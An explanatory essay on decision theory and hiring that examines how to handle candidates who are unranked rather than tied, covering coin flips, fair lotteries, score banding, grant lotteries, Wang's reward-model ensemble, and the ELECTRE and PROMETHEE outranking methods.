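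When two candidates are equal, a coin flip is a good way to choose, because it is quick and neither result is worse. But a system that flips between Ana and Ben because they tie must stop flipping when Ana becomes Ana-plus, so four extra orders a week raise her chance of getting the job from 50% to 100%. If Ana and Ben are an unranked pair, that jump makes no sense. Ana-plus is still not better than Ben, so if their relation made a coin flip acceptable before the improvement, it should still do so afterwards.

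### Picking and choosing

Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, complains that AI design assumes either that one option is better or that the options are equally good and "you can just flip a coin". It is disputed whether a coin flip is also acceptable when no option is better and they are not equally good.

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, selecting an option for a reason that favours it over the others, from *picking*, selecting one when no reason does. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of being offered a bowl of apparently identical candies. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have no reason to take one candy over another, and if you wait for a reason you will go without. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also thought it could be rational to pick a hotel without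 comparing them all in detail, to save effort.

The candies are a clear tie, since you would take one if it were slightly bigger. The example therefore supports flipping a coin between equals, but extending this to unranked pairs requires a further argument.

Chang thinks the right response depends on how the options relate. The table combines the verdicts in *Hard Choices* and *Human in the Loop!*.

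| How Ana and Ben compare | Chang's view of the response | May their relation justify a coin flip? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Pick either one | Yes |
| Incomparable | "Plump" for either one, outside the scope of rational choice | Yes |
| "Better" is too vague to settle it | Sharpen the concept either way | Yes |
| Nobody knows who is better | Treat them like two black boxes | Yes |
| On a par | Commit to one, or drift into one | No |

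When Chang says that a coin flip is never *intrinsically* permissible between options on a par, "intrinsically" means on the basis of how the options relate. An *extrinsic* reason, such as saving time, may still justify it. (The row about ignorance needs a qualification. If a recruiter thinks it 70% likely that Ana is better, a coin flip throws that information away, and if one more phone call would settle the matter, the recruiter should make the call.)

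The argument for treating parity differently from equality is that each relation has its own fitting response, and picking fits equality. Careers in law and philosophy may be on a par, and *Hard Choices* calls it "intrinsically irrational" to flip a coin between them. But two relations could call for the same response. On Chang's own view, an employer can hire either Ana or Ben without acting against the reasons, and so can defend hiring whoever wins the flip. Any mistake must then lie in the procedure. Yet Chang considers it rational to "drift" into a legal career because it is the easiest path or will please one's parents. It is hard to see why drifting should be rational if flipping is not, since the person who flips a coin at least admits to having no decisive reason.

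Chang's view fits how people behave when a lot is at stake. Few people would roll a die to choose between two mortgages, even after concluding that neither was better. But they may refuse only because they doubt their conclusion and want to check it again before signing.

Wang thinks that whether a coin flip may settle a choice depends on how important the choice is. One of Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and Wang agrees that tossing a coin often seems unfitting in a case like that. In a choice between a holiday in Barcelona, with Gaudí's architecture, and a cheaper one in Lisbon, Wang finds arbitrary picking "entirely appropriate". Both choices can pass the small-improvement test, so they have the same structure. Chang can't separate them by importance, because *Hard Choices* includes haircuts and toaster ovens among the possible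 hard choices.

In practice the two views often lead to the same verdict. Choosing a toaster doesn't merit a week's thought, and Chang can say that the time saved excuses flipping a coin. A self-driving car has fractions of a second to choose, and Wang points out that handing every hard choice back to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create new hazards. The views differ when there is plenty of time. According to Chang, someone with a free afternoon to choose between two holidays on a par would still have no good basis for tossing a coin. That seems too strict, and Wang's view is more plausible here.

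The implications of Wang's view for hiring are less clear. For a company filling its three-hundredth warehouse job, choosing between Ana and Ben is like choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but the decision may mean months of income to the two candidates. Unlike the cities, they can also complain about how the company chose.

### Fairness to the people in the draw

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice between people, and argues that a utilitarian approach can't answer the question properly. In standard utility theory, if giving a kidney to either of two patients is worth 10, a fair lottery between them is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10, which is also 10, so holding the lottery neither adds nor loses value. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, traces this problem to the economist Peter Diamond, who objected in 1967 that people do consider the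 lottery better, because it is fair.

Broome's explanation relies on the idea of a *claim*, a reason for giving someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally. With one kidney and two equal claims, the only perfectly fair outcome is that neither patient gets it, which would be a terrible waste. A lottery is second best because it gives the patients equal chances but not equal outcomes. Piller gives the example of children who would rather have no Sunday outing than see a sibling win the draw for where to go. On Broome's theory, their complaint about unfairness is valid.

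This gives an employer a reason for drawing lots that doesn't depend on how Ana and Ben compare as employees. Chang could accept it as an extrinsic reason. But it applies only if applicants have claims to the job. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that merit can give an applicant such a claim once there is an opening. A private employer might reply that it owes applicants only honest consideration, in which case a lottery would be optional.

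Even if Ana and Ben have claims, those claims may not be equal. If claims depend on overall merit, the claims of unranked candidates will also be unranked. Giving two people the same chance whenever neither has the stronger claim is a natural rule, but it leads to a contradiction if Ana, Ana-plus and Ben all apply. Ben should have the same chance as each of the other two, yet Ana-plus should have a better chance than Ana. No three numbers can meet these conditions, so chances fail for the same reason as a single score. The employer can avoid the contradiction by leaving Ana out, since someone better has applied, and flipping a coin between Ana-plus and Ben.

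Broome would object to leaving her out. If people with equal claims deserve equal chances, he argues, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance. He therefore favours a *weighted lottery*, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If the weighted sums measured claims, Ana-plus's small improvement on Ana would raise her chance against Ben only from 50% to 50.4% at *w* = 0.5. The choice of *w* would also matter much less. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise Ana's chance against Ben from 47% to 53%, whereas in a ranking the same change takes her from certain defeat to certain victory.

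The drawback is that a worse candidate can win. If Cleo joins Ana and Ben in the draw at *w* = 0.5, she has a 26% chance of getting the job, although both of them are better. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised this objection with a starker case, in which one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger. It would be very unfair for the second patient to win the medicine in a weighted lottery.

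Jain and colleagues respond with a *partial lottery*, which randomises only near the cut-off. Suppose 400 people apply for 100 interviews. The top 50 get interviews automatically, and the next 100 enter a weighted lottery for the other 50. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, where the task was to find people who would stay out of work for at least a year without help. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time on average, and allocating half the places by partial lottery lowered that figure by only 0.8%. The loss was small because the predictions were little help in telling which people near the cut-off would stay unemployed.

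They also tried using disagreement between 11 models, each trained on a different sample of the data, to decide who entered the lottery. If all 11 models ranked someone in the top quarter, that person got help. If only some did, the person entered the lottery, with a better chance the more models ranked them there. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. But the models disagreed because they were trained on different data, not because they weighed productivity against team spirit differently.

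### Bands of test scores

Employers who test applicants have long had a way of treating close scores as equal. In *score banding*, everyone within a certain distance of the top score counts as tied, and the employer chooses among them in some other way. The usual width depends on the standard deviation of the scores, *s*, and on the test's reliability, *r*, which is 1 if there is no measurement error:

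band width = 1.96 × *s* × √(1 − *r*) × √2

With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in one score is 10 × √0.2, or 4.5 points. The error in the difference between two scores is larger by a factor of √2, or 6.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96, the conventional figure for 95% confidence, gives a band of 12.4 points. If the top applicant scored 90, the band extends down to 77.6 and includes someone who scored 78. With a *fixed* band, the employer hires everyone in the band before considering anyone below it. A *sliding* band moves down once the employer hires the top scorer. If the next best score is 88, the band then extends down to 75.6.

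Banding became popular in the United States partly because it let employers keep using tests while hiring more people from groups with lower average scores. According to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a university course outline, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed the earlier method of scoring applicants only against others from their own group, while banding withstood legal challenges. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) sets out the views of supporters, critics and neutral observers. The most heated argument was about whether employers should choose within a band using criteria likely to increase diversity. Employers can also choose within a band by drawing lots. Always taking the highest scorer in the band reproduces the original ranking.

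The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding is "fatally flawed logically". In a band from 78 to 90, the 12 points between the top and bottom scores make no difference, while the one point between 78 and 77 decides who is in the band. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that this is inconsistent but denies that it is fatal, since many other measurement and decision systems share the inconsistency. Pass marks in exams are an example. That is a fair answer to the charge of illogic, but the fact that other systems share the inconsistency is not much of a reason to use banding.

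The width of the band is a more practical problem. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* shows that when reliability is moderate to low, a band is likely to be wider than the standard deviation and to include a large proportion of the applicants. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70, the band from 90 down to 77.6 includes about 22% of applicants. At a reliability of 0.5, the band would extend down to 70.4 and include nearly half.

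Score differences within a band can also be informative. If ability and measurement error both follow bell curves, as is usually assumed, the person who scored 90 has about a 95% chance of being truly better at what the test measures than the person who scored 78, but only about a 61% chance of being better than someone who scored 88. So an employer loses very little by flipping a coin between 90 and 88, but discards good evidence by flipping one between 90 and 78.

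A band, like a margin, only allows for measurement error. Ana and Ben's scores contain none, so their band would have no width and would group them only if their totals were identical.

### Drawing lots for research grants

Some research funders now openly use lotteries. Peer reviewers can usually recognise the best and worst proposals, but they often disagree about those in between. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) note that agreement is particularly low near the *funding line*, the point in the ranking where the money runs out. Their statistical model estimates each proposal's rank along with a range of uncertainty. Proposals clearly above the line get money, those clearly below it don't, and those whose range crosses the line enter a lottery.

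The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* reports that, after a pilot with postdoctoral fellowships, applicants and reviewers have generally accepted decisions made by lot. In March 2021 the foundation first used lots for project grants in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering, where they affected 9 of 278 proposals, or about 3%. It has since allowed them in all its funding schemes. The Swiss account in the University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* stresses that the lottery isn't meant to replace peer review.

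The foundation describes these proposals as equally good, and Heyard and colleagues' model treats them as hard to tell apart. But some might be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other overall. For example, one proposal may be original but badly planned, and another careful but unsurprising. If reviewers disagree because they value originality differently, adding reviewers will give a more precise estimate of their average opinion. Eventually the model will rank one proposal clearly ahead, and the choice will no longer go to a lottery, even though the extra reviews haven't made either proposal better than the other.

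Other funders leave more to chance. New Zealand began drawing lots in a national scheme in 2015, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation followed in 2017. Matthews, in *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*, describes how the Volkswagen Foundation's design awards half the grants by peer review and half by lottery. The Austrian Science Fund adopted the same design for a programme of its own. Recipients thought that the lottery helped niche subjects, since juries tend to come from large disciplines. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that researchers who monitored the Volkswagen scheme found a more diverse group of grantees. That finding does not show whether the money also produced better research.

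In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that uses a draw for more than breaking ties. Assessors decide only whether each application for a small research grant is good enough, and all those that pass enter the draw. The assessors therefore don't have to rank a historian's proposal against a linguist's. But an outstanding proposal has the same chance as one that barely passed, even though the assessors might easily have agreed on which was better.

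### One rule at ten employers

The method of breaking ties matters more when many employers share it. Suppose ten employers each have one interview left and must choose between Ana and Ben. If all ten use software that breaks ties alphabetically, Ana gets every interview and Ben gets none. If each flips its own fair coin, the chance that Ben loses every time is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The employers give ten interviews either way, but with coin flips Ana and Ben would get five each on average.

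The flips have to be independent. If a vendor draws one random number for each applicant and all ten employers use it, Ben has a 1 in 2 chance of losing everywhere. This could easily happen by accident, because programmers often fix the starting point of a random number generator, called the *seed*, to make their results reproducible. Recording a separate seed for each vacancy would keep the draws independent and let an auditor check them.

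Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools. They build on work by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argued in 2022 that an arbitrary rejection by one employer need not wrong anyone, but that the same rejection by every employer can shut a person out of a whole field. Jain and colleagues measure this with the *systemic exclusion rate*, the proportion of people every decision-maker rejects.

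In the earlier example, with 400 applicants for 100 interviews, ten employers with identical rankings would reject the same 300 people, a systemic exclusion rate of 75%. If each employer instead ran its own partial lottery, with even chances for the 100 people near the cut-off, almost all of those people would get an interview somewhere, and the rate would fall to about 62.5%. In Jain and colleagues' simulations, where each employer had a slightly different estimate of the applicants' claims, partial lotteries could reduce the rate by more than 20% when there were more than two employers. They lowered expected utility by about 2%. In hiring, expected utility means the share of interviewed people whom the company would go on to hire.

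Most of this literature is about mistakes that many employers make about the same people, but none of the ten employers made a mistake about Ben. Each one interviewed a candidate who is not worse than he is, and better data would not have helped him. The case for independent draws is therefore stronger for unranked pairs than for prediction errors, which employers can also reduce by improving their models.

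The numbers make the problem look worse than it is at the final stage of hiring, because Ana can accept only one job. If all ten employers offer her one, nine will have to choose someone else, and Ben is the obvious choice. He has no such protection at the interview stage, because Ana can accept all ten invitations.

Variation among human recruiters may not give Ben the chance that a lottery would. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute, because social biases can concentrate the bad results on the same marginalised groups. But they don't recommend lotteries everywhere. Randomising criminal verdicts would be unfair, because a court has to judge each defendant's case separately, not compare it with others.

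But if employers draw lots only when scores are exactly equal, Ben will hardly ever benefit. At any weight other than 0.5, one of the two candidates is ahead, so software that compares only their totals won't flip a coin. To include Ben in the draw, it would need another way to detect that neither candidate is better.

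## Which ranking methods can leave candidates unranked?

Ranking by dominance leaves Ana and Ben unranked because each leads on one attribute. Other methods rank more pairs but still leave some unranked. Some of these methods use a range of weights instead of a single one, and others, known as outranking methods, treat the attributes as voters.

### Dominance and the number of attributes

*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that a finite pool always contains at least one candidate whom no other candidate dominates, and that finding all of them can require comparing every pair. For 2,404 applicants, that is about 2.9 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer.

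The trouble is that dominance ranks too few pairs. It doesn't even rank Ana above Cleo, and such cases multiply as the employer adds attributes. Suppose that the attributes are independent of each other and no two candidates have the same score on any of them. The first candidate in a random pair leads on any given attribute with a chance of 1/2, so she leads on all *m* of them with a chance of (1/2)^*m*. The second candidate has the same chance of leading on all of them. One of the two therefore dominates with a chance of 2 × (1/2)^*m*, and the chance that the pair is unranked is

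1 − 2^(1 − *m*)

| Attributes | Pairs left unranked | Unbeaten candidates in a pool of 2,404, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8 |
| 3 | 75% | 36 |
| 5 | 94% | 236 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1,604 |

With ten attributes, two thirds of the applicants would remain in contention. With fourteen, the number Workable advertises, only one in 8,192 pairs of applicants could be ranked.

Real attributes are rarely independent. For two attributes that follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the share of unranked pairs from a half to a third, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it to two thirds. Adding an attribute can remove the ranking between two candidates, but it can't create one if each candidate is already better on some attribute. For example, Ben no longer dominates Cleo if she lives nearer the warehouse and the employer decides that this counts.

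Wang objects that dominance can't separate a hard case from a tie or from a clear case. An employer who would give up exactly 50 orders a week for one more point on the colleagues' rating regards Ana and Ben as tied, while one who can only say that a point is worth somewhere between 33 and 75 orders can't rank them. Dominance gives the same result for both employers, and for Ana and Cleo too. A weighted sum, the usual next step, doesn't identify the hard cases either, because it makes every pair either ranked or tied. Wang calls this the *Identification Problem*, meaning that systems designed to find the best option can't identify when two options are neither ranked nor equal.

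According to Wang, measuring how evenly a system spreads its probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. A system that gives Ana and Ben a 50% chance each may have too little information about them, or it may treat them as equal. Wang accepts that older software has the same limitation and that people have been content to use it anyway. He thinks the limitation matters more when a system makes a wide variety of decisions with little supervision. When experts agree that a choice is hard, a system that can't identify hard choices fails to match their judgement, even if all its information is correct.

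### A range of weights

To rank more pairs of candidates than dominance does, a method needs some information about what the employer wants. Brans and De Smet (2016), in *PROMETHEE Methods*, stress that nobody can treat a problem with several criteria without such information. The employer can supply some of it by giving a range of weights instead of an exact weight. One candidate then ranks above another only if she has the higher total at every weight in the range.

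By the totals at 0.4 and 0.6 in the earlier table, Ana ranks above Cleo and Ana-plus ranks above Ana. Ben stays unranked against both Ana and Ana-plus, as the small-improvement argument requires.

A wider range leaves more pairs unranked. When two candidates each lead on one attribute, they stay unranked if the larger lead is less than 1.5 times the smaller, because 0.6/0.4 is 1.5. If both attributes are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10, this happens for about 13% of all pairs.

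| Weights on productivity | Pairs left unranked |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24% |
| 0 to 1 (dominance) | 50% |

The effect at the top of the list is even larger. In a pool of this kind with 2,404 applicants, dominance leaves about eight unbeaten, while the range from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves only 1.3 on average. The second figure hardly changes as the pool grows, so an employer with one vacancy would usually have a single winner. This result requires some applicants to be near the maximum on both attributes. If very productive people tend to be poor colleagues, more candidates will be unbeaten. Whether or not they do, a shortlist of 100 will contain many unranked pairs.

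### Weights worked out from judgements

Few employers could say offhand that their weights run from 0.4 to 0.6. *Robust ordinal regression*, introduced in 2008, works the range out from comparisons that the employer finds easy:

1. The employer compares some people they know well. Suppose they judge that someone with 7 for productivity and 4 for team spirit is better than someone with 4 and 6, and that someone with 4 and 7 is better than someone with 6 and 4.
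2. The software removes the weights that conflict with these judgements. The first judgement requires 3*w* to be more than 2(1 − *w*), so *w* is above 0.4. The second requires 3(1 − *w*) to be more than 2*w*, so *w* is below 0.6.
3. The software compares every pair of applicants at all the remaining weights. Ana is *necessarily* at least as good as Cleo if her total is at least as high at every one of them, and *possibly* at least as good as Ben if it is at least as high at one or more.

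Here Ana is necessarily at least as good as Cleo, while Ana and Ben are each only possibly at least as good as the other. According to *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012), necessary preference is transitive but may leave pairs unranked, while possible preference compares every pair. But possible preference is not transitive. For example, Ana is possibly at least as good as Ben, and Ben is possibly at least as good as Ana-plus, but no weight makes Ana at least as good as Ana-plus.

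With many attributes, the software can't try every weighting. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) solves two linear optimisation problems for each ordered pair of options. One tests whether any scoring function compatible with the judgements puts the first option at least as high as the second, and the other tests whether any puts it lower. If none puts it lower, the first option is necessarily at least as good.

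The software can consider curved scoring functions as well as weighted sums, and this affects how many pairs it ranks. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) applied a method of this type to a set of countries. With flexible curves, five countries had no other country above them. When each attribute's value had to rise in a straight line, the same kind of calculation put all the countries in one complete order. This assumption about the shape of the functions removed every unranked pair, even though the judgements were no more decisive.

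*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* separates methods that leave pairs unranked because information about a person's preferences is limited from methods that treat unranked pairs as part of the preferences themselves. It puts robust methods in the first group. On that reading, the employer has a more exact weight, which further questions would reveal. But suppose the software tests whether *w* is above 0.5 by asking whether someone with 7 and 4 is better than someone with 4 and 7, and the employer thinks hard and concludes that neither is better. Robust ordinal regression adds no constraint for that answer, so the result is the same as if the software had never asked.

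### A jury of reward models

Wang's own proposal treats the range as permanent. He starts from an idea of Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury in which each juror holds one permissible ranking. Wang suggests building an AI agent with several *reward models*, the parts of a system that score its options. Each model would be a weighted sum with slightly different weights, and the agent would need them to be unanimous:

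- If every model scores Ana higher than Cleo, the agent prefers Ana.
- If every model gives two candidates equal scores, the agent is indifferent.
- If the models disagree, the agent classifies the choice as hard.

Machine learning ensembles usually combine their members' predictions by voting or averaging to get a more accurate answer. That would defeat the purpose here, because averaging a model with a weight of 0.4 and one with a weight of 0.6 gives a weighted sum with a weight of 0.5, which ties Ana with Ben and ranks Ana-plus above him.

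Two models, one at each end of the range, are enough for the hiring example. If Ana improves to Ana-plus, the models still rank her and Ben differently, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. Unlike dominance, the agent can also distinguish a hard case from a tie. But it treats candidates as tied only if their scores are identical on both attributes, because two models with different weights can't both give equal totals to candidates whose scores differ. An employer who thought two very different candidates were exactly equal couldn't express that judgement.

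Wang distinguishes his ensemble from *robust optimisation*, which also uses more than one set of weights. Robust optimisation assumes that one set is correct but unknown, while the ensemble assumes that none is uniquely correct. He adds that robust optimisation uses continuous ranges where the ensemble uses separate models, but for weighted sums of two attributes this makes no difference, because only the ends of the range matter. A bigger difference is that robust optimisation usually picks the option with the best worst case. Ana's lowest total in the range is 6.0 and Ben's is 6.2, so it would choose Ben. Because each candidate's worst-case total is a single score, ranking by it again produces a complete ranking.

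Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model, so it may not suit split-second decisions.

### Who sets the range?

Whoever chooses the weights still has power over the ranking when they set a range instead of a single weight. A manager who wants Ana can propose a range from 0.52 to 0.6, which ranks her above Ben at every weight while appearing to allow for disagreement. Someone who wants people to make the decision can widen the range until the software ranks hardly any candidates.

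Errors at the edges of a range do less harm than errors in a single weight, though. In the evenly spread pool, moving a single weight from 0.5 to 0.51 reverses the order of about 0.7% of pairs. Widening the range by 0.01 at each end affects more pairs, about 1.2%, but it leaves them unranked rather than putting the wrong candidate ahead. An employer who can't justify 0.4 over 0.39 can therefore choose the wider range, although someone must then settle more pairs in another way.

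The employer can also use the small-improvement test to check the range. Suppose Ana's productivity rises to 10, the highest possible score. At a weight of 0.4 she still trails Ben, by 6.4 to 6.8, so she remains unranked against him under the range from 0.4 to 0.6. If the employer thinks that 200 orders a week would plainly make her the better candidate, the range is too wide, and its lower end has to rise to at least 0.44. Repeating the exercise with Ben's team spirit tests the upper end. This method is much better than choosing round numbers, though the employer may have no precise opinion about where Ana becomes better.

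Different people may also accept different ranges of weightings. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses the example of a dean who ranks students from three perspectives, called egalitarian, extreme and moderate, each with its own set of weightings. Within each perspective, the claim that one student is at least as good as another can be true, false or unknown. A single range covering all three perspectives would not distinguish a claim that is unknown in every perspective from one that is true in some and false in the others. A hiring panel would want to know which it was, because in the second case its members have a disagreement to discuss.

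### Majorities and vetoes

*Outranking methods* test whether there is enough support for the claim that one candidate is at least as good as another. If there is, the first candidate *outranks* the second. Bernard Roy introduced this approach in France in the 1960s with the ELECTRE family of methods. In *Electre Methods* (2010), Figueira, Greco and colleagues list personnel recruiting among the uses of these methods.

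In ELECTRE, an attribute's weight is the number of votes it has, not an exchange rate. Suppose productivity and team spirit each have half the votes, the required majority is 0.6, and the *indifference threshold* is 1, so a candidate who trails by one point or less on an attribute still counts as level on it.

| Claim | Productivity | Team spirit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is at least as good as Ben | Yes | No | 0.5 |
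| Ben is at least as good as Ana | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Ana is at least as good as Cleo | Yes | Yes (one point behind) | 1 |
| Cleo is at least as good as Ana | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Ben is at least as good as Cleo | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Cleo is at least as good as Ben | Yes (one point behind) | No | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben both outrank Cleo, and she outranks neither of them. Neither Ana nor Ben outranks the other, so ELECTRE classifies them as incomparable. Dominance couldn't place Ana above Cleo because Cleo has a small lead in team spirit, but the threshold discounts that lead.

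The same threshold also makes ELECTRE ignore real improvements. Ana-plus is only 0.2 points ahead of Ana, so each outranks the other, and ELECTRE rates them indifferent even though Ana-plus dominates. Lowering the threshold for team spirit to 0.1 would let ELECTRE rank Ben-plus above Ben, but it would also restore Cleo's lead over Ana and leave those two incomparable. ELECTRE's "indifferent" isn't a strict tie, since it can mean that two people are merely close, and it isn't transitive. In a series of candidates who each improve on the last by 0.2 points, ELECTRE would rate every neighbouring pair indifferent, even if the first candidate was poor and the last excellent.

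The votes also don't reflect the size of a lead once it exceeds the threshold. An applicant who scores 0 for productivity and 5.1 for team spirit handles no orders but leads Ana on team spirit by 1.1, and the two would be incomparable under ELECTRE. The example is slightly unfair, because a majority means little with only two criteria voting. Figueira and colleagues recommend the methods for problems with more than five criteria, up to twelve or thirteen.

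Large differences do matter through a *veto threshold*. A candidate who trails another by more than this threshold on any attribute can't outrank the other, however strong her support elsewhere. Suppose the employer gives productivity 0.7 of the votes. Ana now outranks Ben on productivity alone, and he doesn't outrank her. But if team spirit has a veto threshold of 2.5, her four-point deficit there stops her from outranking him, so the two are incomparable again.

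Figueira and colleagues illustrate the rules with two options scored out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria. Option 1 scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and option 2 scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. A weighted sum puts option 1 ahead by 8.125 to 8.1, but raising option 2's 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the order. In their version of ELECTRE, an option keeps a criterion's full support if it trails by up to 1, loses all of it if it trails by more than 2, and keeps part of it in between. Option 1 is at least as good as option 2 on three criteria and trails by 3.1 on the fourth, so its support is 0.75. Option 2 trails by 1.2 on two criteria, where it keeps most of the support, and has full support on the other two, for a total of 0.9. (The paper prints 0.8, but its terms add up to 0.9.) If the required majority is 0.8, only option 2 outranks the other. If it is 0.7, each outranks the other, and they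 count as indifferent. Adding a veto threshold of 3 prevents option 1 from outranking option 2, because its deficit of 3.1 is too large, so only option 2 outranks the other at either majority.

A sudden veto at exactly 3 would be as arbitrary as any other sharp boundary, so the version called ELECTRE III phases the veto in. If option 1 trailed by 2.9, its overall support would still be 0.75, but the gap would be nine tenths of the way from the point where that criterion stops supporting option 1 to a full veto. The method multiplies the overall support by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.75), which reduces it to 0.3.

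Outranking doesn't always produce a partial order. Suppose candidate A scores 2, 0 and 1 on three attributes, B scores 1, 2 and 0, and C scores 0, 1 and 2. A beats B on two of the three attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Majority comparisons alone produce a cycle here, so ELECTRE's ranking versions need a second stage to turn the outranking results into an order. That stage can make the comparison of two options depend on which others are in the pool, which is again the problem of rank reversal. Figueira and colleagues reply that such a reversal shows that the original comparison was fragile. They also deny that ELECTRE's weights and vetoes have true values in the decision maker's mind. The analyst and the decision maker build them together, and the results help people examine a problem but aren't presented as revealing the best option.

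That makes it harder to say what an employer can conclude when ELECTRE finds two candidates incomparable. Figueira and colleagues define incomparability as an absence of clear and positive reasons for preference or indifference, and *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) still uses much the same definition. Chang's philosophy committee had positive evidence that neither writer had shown more talent. The definition covers that committee, but it applies equally to one that hadn't read the writers' work.

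### Flows in and out

PROMETHEE, a newer family of outranking methods from Brussels, compares each candidate with the whole pool. *How to select and how to rank projects* (Brans, Vincke and Mareschal, 1986) sets out its two main versions. The first step gives every ordered pair a *preference index*, the share of the weight on attributes where the first candidate has a large enough lead. With equal weights and an indifference threshold of 1, Ana and Ben each have an index of 0.5 over the other and 0.5 over Cleo. Cleo has 0 over both, since her one-point lead over Ana doesn't exceed the threshold.

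A candidate's *leaving flow* is the sum of her indices over everyone else, and her *entering flow* is the sum of everyone else's indices over her.

| | Leaving flow | Entering flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one candidate above another if her leaving flow is at least as high, her entering flow is at least as low, and at least one of the two is strictly better. If each candidate is better on one flow, it classes them as incomparable. If both flows are equal, it classes them as indifferent. Ana and Ben have equal flows, so PROMETHEE I classes this unranked pair as indifferent, even though it is designed to allow for incomparability.

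Now Ana-plus applies. Ben leads her on team spirit and she leads him on productivity, so his leaving flow rises to 1.5 and his entering flow to 1.0. Ana's flows don't change, because a difference of 0.2 points is below the threshold. Ben now has the better leaving flow and Ana the better entering flow, so they are incomparable under PROMETHEE I. If Ben-plus applies as well, all four candidates have the same flows, and Ana and Ben are tied again, although neither of them has changed.

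The threshold can also turn the tie into a ranking. If it is zero and Ana, Ben and Cleo are the only applicants, Ben ranks above Ana because he leads Cleo on both attributes and Ana leads her on only one. How each compares with Cleo may be useful to know, but it is a strange reason to call Ben a better candidate than Ana.

Dejaegere's thesis criticises PROMETHEE I on related grounds, concluding that its incomparability relation doesn't fit the general meaning of "incomparability". Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) propose an alternative, PROMETHEE γ, which compares the weighted criteria that favour one option with those that favour the other. This method focuses on the conflict between two candidates' strengths, whereas PROMETHEE I uses only their overall totals against the pool.

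PROMETHEE II produces a complete ranking by sorting candidates on their net flow, which is the leaving flow minus the entering flow. In the pool of Ana, Ana-plus, Ben and Cleo, the first three all have a net flow of 0.5, so their incomparabilities become ties. More often, the subtraction puts incomparable candidates in a strict order. Brans and colleagues admit that a complete ranking is easier to use but think the partial one contains more realistic information.

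### How many pairs each method leaves unranked

The five candidates form ten pairs. This example assumes that neither Ana nor Ana-plus can be ranked against Ben or Ben-plus, so four of the pairs are unranked. With the settings above, the methods classify the ten pairs as follows.

| Method | Ranked | Reported as tied or indifferent | Left unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum at *w* = 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
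| Dominance | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| ELECTRE | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| PROMETHEE I | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PROMETHEE II | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Only the weight range gets all ten pairs right, and it does so because the ends of the range suit this example. The table is more useful for showing that a method's name and the number of pairs it leaves unranked are poor guides to its accuracy. ELECTRE leaves the correct four pairs unranked but misses both small improvements. PROMETHEE I can represent incomparability but produces none here.

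In a larger example, Brans and colleagues compare six proposed hydroelectric power stations on six criteria, including power, construction cost and the number of villages to evacuate. Dominance ranks none of the 15 pairs. Based on the published flows, PROMETHEE I ranks nine pairs and leaves six incomparable, while PROMETHEE II ranks all 15.

The complete list puts the fifth project first and the second project next. PROMETHEE I also ranks the fifth above all the others, so a government with money for one station can safely use the list. But in PROMETHEE I, the second project is incomparable with all four projects below it on the list. It is the cheapest to build and would displace only one village, but it has the lowest power, the highest maintenance cost and the worst security level. If the government can build two stations, the partial order leaves three contenders for second place, while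 the complete list shows only the second project there.

Because nobody can set the thresholds exactly, Brans and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on them. They randomly varied the thresholds in 21 problems by up to 20%. On average, about 2.4% of the links in PROMETHEE's partial rankings changed, compared with 6.0% to 7.8% for ELECTRE III. Brans had developed PROMETHEE, so the comparison isn't independent. Both methods were least stable when the criteria disagreed strongly and when differences between options lay close to a threshold, which is plausible. Strong disagreement between the criteria also makes Ana and Ben hard to rank.

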